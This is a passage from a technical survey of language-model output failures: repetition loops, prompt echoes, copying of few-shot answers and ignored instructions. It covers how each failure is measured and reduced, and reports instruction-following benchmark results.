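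A graph task shows how repetition could arise. At a junction with five paths, the training examples take the right path 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the right path from the others splits the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable single step, and greedy decoding takes it nearly every time. Similarly, in a real answer, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how the letters of a two-letter word were sorted. QwQ-32B continued from the same point without looping.

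For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 tasks to provoke loops. The tasks include long division, square roots and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They separate numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
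| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | Reasoning, commercial | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops affect all types of open model, while statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. The rates are high because of the tasks. On 2025 competition problems, the first model in the table looped in 6.7% of cases. Numerical loops also need careful checking because some correct answers repeat, such as the decimal expansion of 1/7, which repeats the digits 142857.

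Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. Both studies tested the DeepSeek-trained Qwen family, where the total looping rate on the 700 tasks also falls with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, the rate stays near 30% at every size.

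In a statement loop, the model first returns to the same few ideas in different words, with many sentences that begin "Wait" or "But", and only later repeats identical text. A program that looks for identical text will therefore record the loop as starting later than it did.

### Pruned models and small OCR models

Pruning removes parts of a network so that it needs fewer resources to run. It can make repetitive loops much more common even when accuracy stays largely intact. Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model, fine-tuned it to recover lost knowledge, and had it continue encyclopedia passages for 200 tokens.

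| Model | Repetitive outputs, sampling | Repetitive outputs, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Pruned within layers | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

A pruned model may repeat itself because it has lost the close alternatives that would have led it out of a loop. An accuracy test with one-word answers would never show this repetition.

Some small models that read text from images (optical character recognition, or OCR) also loop frequently. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese. They counted an output as degenerate if it hit the token limit and contained repeated sequences. The rate was 1.4% for olmOCR-2-7B, 11.7% for GLM-OCR, 22.0% for DeepSeek-OCR and 34.0% for Gemma-3-4B, a general-purpose model. The two models from the company behind the paper had rates of 0.4%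 and 0.2%, or two pages and one page, a difference too small to rank them.

Fine-tuning on correct transcriptions cut Gemma's looping rate to 16.1% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 0.6% to 3.2%. Further training, which used looping outputs as examples of what to avoid, lowered the rates to 4.0% for Gemma and 1.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A low looping rate does not guarantee good transcriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had one of the lowest transcription scores before fine-tuning, even though it rarely looped.

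### Tight loops and soft loops

The loops described so far mostly repeat exact text. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, call these tight loops and describe a second form, the soft loop, in which a list continues but its entries all become the same answer. They asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as the episodes of a television series. Asked to name the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right, then answered "Volans" for every number from 48 to 88. With its reasoning mode off, it looped on this prompt in seven of eight attempts.

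A soft loop is easy to overlook because the output keeps its format and may end normally, with the right number of entries. A reader can discard everything after the first copy in a tight loop, but in this soft loop, 41 of the 88 list entries look like answers and nearly all of them are wrong.

### Measures of repetition

The usual measure is rep-n, the share of n-grams that are repeats. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens.

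> rep-n = 1 − (unique n-grams ÷ all n-grams)

"No fever no fever no fever no fever" has eight words and seven two-word sequences, or bigrams. "No fever" occurs four times and "fever no" three times, so there are only two different bigrams, and rep-2 is 1 − 2/7 = 0.71. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total, here 2/7 = 0.29, so a low value means a lot of repetition. Lee and colleagues report a "Unique n-gram" rate, but this label can mislead because the rate is actually rep-n, where higher is worse.

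Ordinary text also has a rep-n above zero. The encyclopedia text in Lee and colleagues' study had a rep-3 of 2.6%, compared with 13.3% for a pruned Llama model after standard fine-tuning. Rep-n tends to rise with length, because a longer text reuses more of its words. When outputs differ in length, Lee and colleagues instead divide the number of distinct tokens by the number expected in a random sample of the same length from a fixed vocabulary.

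Compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. It detects repeated passages of very different lengths and doesn't require choosing an n-gram length. Four hundred copies of "no fever" shrink from about 3,600 bytes to under 100. Four copies barely shrink because gzip adds 18 bytes, so the ratio is useless for very short outputs.

A repeated-ending test checks whether an output ends by repeating the same block of text. Lazaridis and colleagues look for a block of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end.

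The simplest measure is the share of outputs that hit the token limit. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), 16 open models continued short neutral openings such as "Actually," without a chat template. Of 256,000 outputs, 6.8% contained a loop, with rates ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. More than 96% of the loops continued until the token limit. The measure therefore counts nearly all loops of this kind, but it also counts good answers that are too long for the limit.

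### Where the measures fail

A clinic may want a record of ten sentences like "The patient did not report any fever at this visit", with a different symptom in each. That record has 100 words and 99 bigrams, of which 28 are unique, so its rep-2 is 0.72, slightly higher than that of the "no fever" loop.

Both measures, by contrast, miss the repetition in the constellation list. In "48 Volans 49 Volans 50 Volans" and so on, the changing numbers make every bigram unique, so rep-2 is zero. The repeated-ending test also misses the repetition because no two lines are identical.

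| Output, counted in words | rep-2 | Ends in an exact repeat? | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No fever" four times | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Record with ten symptoms | 0.72 | No | No |
| "48 Volans" to "88 Volans" | 0.00 | No | Yes |
| The same list without its numbers | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |

Removing list numbers before the test exposes soft loops. Lazaridis and colleagues remove them, then flag any output with four identical consecutive lines. People who labelled 81 outputs without seeing the program's results found repetition in 44. The program had caught 36 of these and raised five false alarms. The eight it missed were either repeated blocks longer than 40 tokens or repeats that varied too much to give four matching lines. A list that alternated between "Volans" and "Vela" could also be missed, because its consecutive lines differ. Another group's program, which looks only for exact repeats,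 caught 26 of the 44, and 12 of its 18 misses were soft loops.

The 40-token cap matters because real loops can have long repeating units. The average repeated phrase in Kwon and Zou's data was 186 characters, or roughly 45 tokens of English.

Published loop rates are hard to compare, because each study draws the line in its own place.

| Study | An output counts as a loop if |
|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | a sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times |
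| Chen and Wang | a span of 4 or more tokens occurs at least 5 times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens |
| Kwon and Zou | a phrase of 10 or more characters occurs at least 5 times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output |
| Lee and colleagues | one sequence of 4 to 16 tokens makes up more than 30% of the output |
| Cardoso and colleagues | it hits the token limit and contains repeated sequences |

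Lee and colleagues' rule, applied to words, flags the correct clinic record as a loop, because one nine-word sequence, from "at this visit" to "did not report any", makes up 81% of it. None of the other rules would flag it. A practical routine is to test every output for an exact repeated ending, repeat the test with list numbers removed, and then read the outputs that hit the token limit but that neither test flagged. Rep-n is better for choosing which outputs to read first than for deciding which ones failed.

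### Sampling and repetition penalties

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest way to reduce looping, and it worked in all the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested. However, a higher temperature does not correct what the model failed to learn. In their graph task, a model at temperature 1 still needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

Repetition penalties act on the loop directly, but a fixed penalty only raises the probability that the loop token must reach before the loop locks. Chen and Wang calculate that with top-p at 0.9, subtracting 1 from the token's score raises this threshold from 90% to about 96%, and subtracting 3 raises it to 99.5%. In long loops, the token's probability often exceeds 99.5%. In ten of their eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the repeated passages locked.

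A frequency penalty grows with every copy. When it covered the whole text, no passage was still locked at the end of the test. But software often counts only recent tokens. With a window of 64 tokens, the default in the popular program llama.cpp, the penalty stopped growing, and more than half of the passages stayed locked across the same ten models.

Strong repetition penalties damage normal text. Lazaridis and colleagues set a multiplicative penalty of 1.30 on one Gemma 4 model and prompted it 30 times for a Rust program. In 22 cases, the code became increasingly broken and the output ran to the length limit. Rust programs use the command "writeln!" many times, and once the penalty had made it improbable, the model wrote "writable!" instead. The penalty also changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus" in refusals. A penalty of 1.15 left the code intact. Few-shot prompts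 carry an extra risk because some software also penalises tokens that appear in the prompt, so the correct label may lose probability simply because a demonstration used it.

### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a penalty that targets repeated sequences. If a token would extend a passage that already occurs earlier in the text, its score falls by an amount that grows exponentially with the length of the match. With the default settings described by Chen and Wang, the penalty for a match of m tokens is

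> 0.8 × 1.75^(m − 2), for m of at least 2

A match of five tokens costs 4.3 and a match of seven costs 13.1, so an ordinary loop soon becomes too expensive to continue.

DRY starts a new match at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk to protect formatting. If a loop never has more than six tokens between two such marks, the match never gets past five tokens and the penalty never exceeds 4.3, however long the loop runs. In a controlled test, 61% of loops with six tokens between marks kept repeating under DRY, compared with 0.2% of those with eight. When six models wrote freely, all 199 loops that appeared despite DRY had seven tokens or fewer between marks. Few-shot classification prompts often use short lines such as "Label: Sports", so a model that continues in that format could produce the kind of loop DRY often fails to stop.

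DRY also lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because calculations reuse the same expressions. Chen and Wang propose penalising a continuation by how often it has already occurred, whatever marks it contains. Adding this count penalty to DRY cut the number of structured outputs that looped to the limit from 150 to 0 out of 1,800. With the count penalty alone, one output looped to the limit and accuracy stayed at its normal level. The count penalty still interferes when the user wants repetition. In 160 attempts at 16 copying tasks, one model succeeded 126 times with its default settings, 76 with the count penalty and 29 with DRY.

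### Changing the model

Training can reduce loops without any penalty at decoding time. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, unlikelihood training lowered the share of repetitive outputs from 7.3% to 5.4%, but it raised the share slightly in a larger Llama model. Their own method trains the model on pairs of continuations that split where a loop began. When they combined it with a change to how the pruned model learns from the original, the share fell to 0.6%, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

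Lazaridis and colleagues edited a few weights by hand. They looked for neurons that raised the probability of the looping token, then switched them off or reversed their effect. On prompts and random seeds that they had not used to choose the edits, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs across four Gemma 4 models. All of these loops came from four prompts that reworded earlier ones, so the edits may not work as well on other tasks. In the 26-billion-parameter model, the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size.

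Reversing the single neuron in the paper's title removed all 13 loops in 128 outputs on the prompts used to find the neuron. On new prompts, loops fell only from six to four in 96 outputs, and the number of outputs that ended normally dropped from 90 to 81.

Models that looped less did not always finish more answers. The researchers also applied an existing training method to Qwen3.5-4B, which had looped on 181 of 400 prompts by one detector's count. After training, it looped on none of them but still ran to the token limit on 113 of the 181. With larger token budgets, the edited 26- and 31-billion-parameter Gemma models often spent thousands of tokens correcting themselves about a fact they could not recall. Their wording kept changing, so a count of exact repeats would record these outputs as fixed.

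## Echoing the prompt and copying the examples

In a repetition loop, a model copies its own earlier output. A model can also copy from the prompt, by repeating the instruction or giving an example's answer instead of its own.

### How induction heads copy

An attention head is a part of the network that collects information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and finds the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls this search prefix matching. The search relies on a head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head then raises the probability of the token it found, a step called copying.

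Suppose the output for the ferry prompt begins with "Summarise". The prompt contains this word once, followed by "the", so induction heads promote "the". The next word could be "note" or "roof", since the prompt contains both "the note" and "the roof". But some induction heads match more than one preceding token, and these promote "note" because only "note" follows "Summarise the". Each copied word lengthens the match, so the echo tends to continue.

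The same mechanism can help with a task. If every example in a classification prompt ends with a line such as "Label: Sports", induction heads raise the probability of the words that followed "Label:" earlier in the prompt. This makes the model more likely to answer with an allowed label instead of a sentence, but it also makes "Sports" more likely even when the new article is about something else.

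To find induction heads, researchers give a model the same random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it places, from each token in the second copy, on the token that followed that same token in the first copy. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98.

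Few-shot prompting probably depends more on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, than on induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two types in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Switching off function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads on did about as little damage as switching off random heads. The two types are related, since many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training. But a model could perhaps lose much of its verbatim copying and still learn from examples.

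### Which prompts produce echoes

Okulska and colleagues ran four experiments to find out what causes prompt echoes in small instruction-tuned models. They used six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and built two sets of 384 prompts that tend to produce echoes.

For set A, each model wrote short texts such as explanations and code snippets. The researchers gave each text back to the same model as a prompt and kept the text if at least one of ten outputs repeated 40% of it in one stretch. For set B, they fed each model's answer back to it as the next prompt, did this ten times, and kept the last answer. Many of these prompts sound like an assistant's reply and ask for nothing. Because the researchers selected or built the prompts for echoing, the rates don't estimate how often users would see an echo.

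The table shows the first experiment's results for set B, counting outputs that began with at least 40% of the prompt.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, quantised | 5.51% | 12.50% | 15.36% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.27% | 10.16% | 12.50% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 8.95% | 9.38% | 9.11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.13% | 3.65% | 3.65% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.27% | 1.30% | 1.56% |
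| OLMo-2 13B | 0.29% | 0.52% | 1.56% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.52% |

The highest rate, 15.36%, is 59 of 384 prompts. Most models echoed more at low temperatures, so random sampling alone doesn't explain the echoes. For Gemma, temperature mainly affected how much of the prompt an echo copied. At temperature 1.0, none of its echoes on this set reached the end of the prompt, whereas at temperature 0 most did. A single sampled token that differs from the prompt can end a copy, and greedy decoding makes such a token less likely.

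Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Across both sets at temperature 1.0, it raised SmolLM2's echo rate from 1.95% to 5.19% but lowered the smaller OLMo model's rate from 0.61% to 0.38%. The quantised models also ran in different software from the originals, which may explain some of the change.

In the second experiment, the researchers searched the public instruction-tuning data of two model families for the first five words of each prompt. For OLMo, they found a match for 32.63% of the prompts that produced echoes and 9.38% of those that did not. For SmolLM, the figures were 26.33% and 17.97%. Memorised text may therefore contribute to echoing, but most echoed prompts had no match. The test is also crude, because many unrelated texts can share an opening such as "Here is an example of". The search also did not cover the much larger pretraining data.

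### Starting an echo and continuing it

For the third experiment, the researchers collected 128 prompts that had produced no echoes in screening. They forced each answer to begin with the first two, three or five tokens of the prompt, then let the model continue freely. Gemma echoed the prompt in 16.1% of outputs with two forced tokens, 31.0% with three and 39.9% with five.

Qwen's results were similar, at 12.7%, 24.3% and 39.8%. It had hardly ever echoed in the first experiment, so it seems to continue an echo readily even though it rarely starts one. The two OLMo models echoed less, staying below 8% even with five forced tokens. The shortest prompts may have 24 tokens, so five forced tokens could supply half of the ten needed to count as an echo.

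The fourth experiment tested the role of induction heads directly. The researchers ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score, switched off the top 16 and repeated the first experiment at temperature 1.0. As a control, they switched off 16 random heads. Each percentage in the table is based on 15,360 outputs.

| Model | All heads on | 16 copying heads off | 16 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
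| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.97% | 0.00% | 4.65% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.97% | 0.04% | 1.47% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.71% | 0.00% | 0.56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62% | 0.01% | 0.28% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.03% |

The evidence that copying heads are necessary for verbatim echoes is clearest in Gemma. Switching off the copying heads reduced its echoes from 764 to none, while switching off random heads reduced them only to 715. Switching off the top eight copying heads left one echo. The evidence from Llama and Qwen is weaker, because switching off random heads also removed at least half of their echoes.

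A rate of zero does not show that the models started doing what the user wanted, because the count includes only exact copies from the start of the output. A model without these heads may still repeat the prompt in other words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues switched off 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence. The model kept the meaning but changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times". Okulska and colleagues' count would miss this kind of echo.

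### Copying an example's answer

Okulska and colleagues did not test few-shot prompts, which also give a model demonstrations to copy. A model that copies one may produce a fluent answer in the right format, so the mistake looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, called an early form of this the "copying effect". They asked GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two open base models of the time, to classify customer reviews as positive or negative. One of the demonstrations was identical to the review to be classified. When that demonstration had the correct label, GPT-J gave the same label in 90.8% of cases and GPT-NeoX in 94.2%. When it had the wrong label, they still repeated that label in 73.9% and 81.7% of cases.

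The wrong-label results are more informative. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly, so it would have given the wrong label about 16% of the time. A demonstration containing the identical review with the wrong label raised that rate to 74%. When the label was correct, accuracy rose from 84% to 91%, but this is weak evidence of copying because copying the label and classifying the review correctly give the same answer.

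The scoring method may have exaggerated the effect. It measured how probable the review was after each label, instead of how probable the label was after the review. When a review has already appeared after "terrible", the model can copy the review itself, which makes it very probable after "terrible" again.

Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, found copied answers in a more realistic task, where models helped users do things such as book a hotel. At each turn, the model had to record what the user wanted, such as a cheap hotel in the north, so that a program could search a database. The researchers read about 20 failed dialogues for each of five models. In about 10% of cases, Tk-Instruct-11B copied the record from an example in the prompt, so the program would search using the example's criteria instead of the user's.

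That is roughly two dialogues from a sample that contained only failures, so it shows that the error occurs but not how often. Other errors were more common. GPT-NeoXT and OPT-IML wrote more than the task required in over half of their failed dialogues, and sometimes invented the user's next turns.

Examples that closely resemble the new case can make a model's output worse even when the model doesn't copy them verbatim. In *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?*, Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Ernie play characters in Chinese conversations, giving them five examples with expert replies. All three models wrote worse replies when every example repeated the current conversation than when the examples came from randomly chosen conversations. The models did not simply copy words from the examples, and the researchers suspect that five versions of one conversation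 contain too little information.

### The copy-rate test

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, measured copying in models that handle both images and text. The models sorted images into four classes after seeing labelled examples. Rostami defined the copy rate as the share of answers that match the label of the most recent example. The classes were balanced, so a model unaffected by the last label would match it about 25% of the time.

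On photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 94% of the time without examples. Adding a single correctly labelled example lowered its accuracy to 43%, and the model copied that example's label in 83% of cases. That label is also the right answer in about 25% of cases. If the model was also right in the 17% of cases where it did not copy, its accuracy would be 42%, close to the measured 43%. Nearly all of its mistakes therefore came from copying the label.

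With more examples, the copy rate fell to between 35% and 42%, and accuracy was between 44% and 61%. Copying the last label was still more common than expected by chance, but it no longer accounted for most of the errors.

Rostami also changed the labels to find out whether models used the examples at all. In the shuffled condition, the examples have each other's labels. In the remapped condition, each class gets an arbitrary name such as "blorp", which a model can learn only from the prompt. The table shows the accuracy that three simple strategies would produce.

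| Strategy | True labels | Shuffled labels | Remapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on prior knowledge | High | High | About 25% |
| Learn the labels from the examples | High | Low | High |
| Copy the last label | About 25% | About 25% | About 25% |

Real models mix these strategies. Qwen2-VL-7B learned the new names, rising from 32% on the photographs without examples to 80% with 16 remapped examples. Qwen2-VL-2B mostly did not learn them and reached only 35% with 16 examples.

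Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, show why it helps to test several conditions. With true labels, its accuracy on photographs fell from 88% without examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered. It could still learn remapped labels. Copying the last label would give about 25% accuracy, so the 12% may reflect a different error. But the 12% comes from one run with at most 40 images, too few to be confident that the true accuracy is below 25%.

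### Copying in text-only models

Images may make copying more likely, since the model has to connect each picture with its label. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, studied text-only models using invented words. In one of their prompts, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt includes the example "big one zud" → "zud-or-um", and the model has to convert "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending from the example would answer "wug-or-um".

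The researchers compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. The comparison leaves out every other answer, so these percentages are not the rates at which the models would write the copied answer.

Suppressing copying did not teach a model the right answer. During further training of a small SmolLM2 model, the researchers penalised ten copying heads for attending to the misleading ending. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Models did learn to write the correct form when trained on synthetic documents containing definitions of endings followed by requests for them. An evaluator who removes copying should also check accuracy, because a different wrong answer may replace the copied one.

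### Prompts that encourage less copying

The simplest precaution is to keep near-duplicates of the test cases out of the examples. Lyu and colleagues had to go further because they gave their examples random labels, which made copying especially harmful. They took the sentences most similar to each test case in a text collection, used the sentences next to them as examples, and labelled these with synonyms of the possible answers, such as "good" when the answers were "great" and "terrible". Across six datasets, the two changes raised GPT-J's average score from 58.5% to 65.8%.

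Telling a model not to copy may not help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small tool-using models that repeat a command that has just failed. Quoting the failed command in the error message made the models about twice as likely to repeat it, and an instruction not to repeat failed commands had no clear effect. Describing the failure without quoting the command eliminated exact repeats under greedy decoding. The task differs from few-shot prompting, but the results suggest that removing unwanted wording from a prompt works better than forbidding the model to use it.

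### Measuring prompt echoes

*Echoing* (2025) reports echoing rates of 5% to 70%, but uses the word to mean that an agent loses its own identity in a conversation with another agent. Okulska and colleagues use it in a narrower sense, closer to "prompt echoing error", a category from research on medical records.

Their prefix test, which looks at the share of the prompt copied at the start of the output, is easy to automate and rarely flags a good answer, but a single extra word at the start defeats it. Consider this invented prompt:

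> Translate the sentence into French: The museum opens at nine on Sundays.

Suppose the model answers, "Sure, translate the sentence into French: The museum opens at nine on Sundays." It has copied all twelve words of the prompt without translating the sentence, but the prefix match is zero because the output begins with "Sure".

A second measure, the longest shared run, detects this echo. It is the longest unbroken sequence of tokens that appears in both the prompt and the output, wherever it starts. Here it covers all 12 words of the prompt if the program ignores capitals and punctuation. Okulska and colleagues used a similar rule to select prompts for set A but counted echoes with the prefix test, which may be one reason the rates on that set were low.

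The longest shared run has the opposite weakness, because some tasks require the model to quote:

> Copy out the sentence that gives the deadline. The fund opened in March. Applications must reach the office by noon on 30 April.

The correct answer is "Applications must reach the office by noon on 30 April." Its ten words are 43% of the prompt's 23, so a 40% threshold would wrongly flag it as an echo, but the prefix test would not flag it.

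Comparing the output with only the instruction works in both cases. The museum output repeats all five words of its instruction, while the correct quotation shares no two consecutive words with its instruction. This comparison also helps with few-shot prompts, where the instruction is often a small part of the prompt. The last row of the table shows the echo of the ferry prompt.

| Output | Prefix match | Longest run, share of whole prompt | Longest run, share of instruction | Failure? |
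|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, translate the sentence…" | 0% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Sentence with the deadline | 0% | 43% | 13% | No |
| "Summarise the note in one sentence." | 7% | 7% | 100% | Yes |

An evaluator can compare the output with the demonstrations and the source in the same way. A long run of words from a demonstration suggests copying, but one from the source is correct in a quotation and often a failure in a summary or translation. None of these measures detects a paraphrased echo, so someone still has to read a sample of the unflagged outputs.

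### Measuring copied answers

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, count an answer as copied if it is wrong and matches the answer to any demonstration. One of their prompts pairs "New York" and "Lyon" with their vowel counts, 2 and 1, and then asks about "Florida". The correct answer is 3, so 1 or 2 would count as copied. By this definition, most of the errors three small models made on three tasks involving words, such as forming plurals, were copies.

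The definition works well when almost every case has its own answer. If the model gives "horses" as the plural of "lamp" and "horses" is in the examples, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In a classification task, the definition can be meaningless. If there are four possible labels and the examples include all of them, every wrong label matches one in the examples and would count as copying.

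For classification, it is better to count matches with one particular example, usually the last, and compare the result with the rate expected by chance. If the model's answers do not depend on the last label, that rate is

> expected match rate = sum over all labels of (share of answers with the label × share of prompts whose last example has it)

With four equally common labels in the last examples, the copy rate expected by chance is 25%. It can be much higher when one label dominates. If a model answers "positive" in 70% of cases and 70% of the prompts end with a positive example, the expected rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so a copy rate of 60% would be no evidence of copying.

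A match rate above chance can have causes other than copying. If the evaluator chose examples that resemble the new case, their labels will often be correct for it, so even a perfect model will often match them. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) also lists biases towards the most frequent label in the prompt and towards words that were common in training. Either bias could raise the match rate if the label it favours also tends to come last.

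Changing one label gives a more direct test. The evaluator runs each prompt twice with greedy decoding, changing only the last example's label between runs. If the answer to an unrelated article switches from "Sports" to "Business" along with that label, the model has probably copied the label.

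## Ignoring instructions

A model can fail to follow the prompt even when it copies nothing. It may do a different task, leave out a part or add one, break a format or length limit, or follow a pattern in the demonstrations that contradicts the written instruction. A program can count many of these failures if the evaluator writes a separate test for each requirement.

### Failures of an early model

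*Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) studied how the wording of instructions affected a version of GPT-3 trained to follow them. The table paraphrases four of the paper's examples.

| Instruction | Output | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write a story about John and mention Hari | A story about John alone | Missing part |
| Write a sentence of at most four words that starts with "What" and mentions Patrick | "What is Patrick's favorite color?" | One word too long |
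| Give a wrong answer to the question "What is the capital of US?" | "Washington, DC" | Different task |
| Write a question about how long an event lasts, based on a sentence about a company's profit | A question about how much of the profit came from the US | Different task |

In another task, GPT-3 had to say whether the answer to a question was a number, a date or a piece of text. It often answered the question instead. The researchers think it did this because the requested task was unusual and answering the question is the usual one. Repeating the three options just before the answer tended to help.

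Rewording the instructions corrected 24 of 100 sampled outputs and made four correct ones wrong, while 31 stayed wrong. In about seven of those 31, the model followed the examples instead of the instruction. This happened mostly in classification, when one label was more common than the others among the examples.

Demonstrations can also contradict an instruction without the prompt's writer noticing. For example, the two demonstrations in the ferry prompt have summaries of 12 and 10 words. If the prompt asked for at most 8 words, a 10-word summary of the ferry note would match the demonstrations but break the instruction. The parsing errors in FLARE may have had a similar cause. Running each test on the demonstrations before the experiment reveals such conflicts.

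### Turning requirements into tests

Suppose instead that the ferry summary must have at most 15 words, mention Calais and contain no digits. A short program can test each requirement.

| Output | At most 15 words | Mentions Calais | No digits | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High winds stopped the Dover–Calais ferry on Tuesday morning. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High winds stopped the Dover–Calais ferry on Tuesday morning, and it sailed again at 14:00. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
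| High winds stopped the ferry on Tuesday morning. | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The outputs pass seven of the nine tests, or 78%, but only one output in three passes them all. The score per requirement shows which instructions cause trouble. The score per response shows how often a user gets everything they asked for. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, write the second score as a product, in which each v is 1 if the response meets that requirement and 0 if it does not:

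> pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

A single failure therefore makes the whole response fail. If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time and the failures are independent, about 60% of its responses meet all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

| Requirements | Fully correct if it meets each 95% of the time | Fully correct if it meets each 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
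| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% |

It is often fair to assume that a model's failures to follow different rules are independent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how often 15 models broke both rules of a pair in the same output. The average correlation across 601 pairs was only 0.07. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text, such as its number of sentences.

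But the multiplication can give a badly wrong estimate when the rates are averages over many models and rules. When prompts had eight rules, Vasileva's models met 41% of the individual rules and all eight in 5.7% of responses. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%. The average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones, and a refusal or a truncated answer can fail all eight rules at once.

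### IFEval and its successors

This method became standard with IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers released in 2023. Typical requirements are to write more than 400 words or to use a keyword exactly three times (*SEIF*, 2026). According to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 types of requirement, and frontier models failed 20% to 40% of the formatting instructions. The best models now score close to the maximum on IFEval. In June 2026, Qwen3.5-27B led the LLM Stats ranking with 95.0%.

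IFBench, released in 2025, has 58 new types of requirement, partly to test whether models had learned only the types in IFEval. Grok 4.3 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, at 83.3%.

Xu and colleagues made the task harder by spreading requirements from IFBench over conversations with four to ten user turns. They kept a conversation only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could meet every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. The best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement in only 48.4% of conversations. Qwen3.5-27B, the leader on IFEval, did so in 22.3% without reasoning and 37.6% with it. A second part of the benchmark has requirements that programs can rarely check, such as a tone or an audience. Models met 90.6% of these requirements when each was counted separately.

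Other benchmarks use longer lists of requirements. AgentIF takes its instructions from real applications of AI agents. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) has models write whole documents and checks both format and content.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Requirements per prompt | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 1–3 | 95.0% |
| IFBench | 300 | 1–2 | 83.3% |
| ComplexIF, format | 1,245 | 1–3 | 48.4% |
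| ComplexIF, tone, audience and similar | 1,471 | 1–20 | 76.5% |
| AgentIF | 707 | 11.9 on average | Below 30% |
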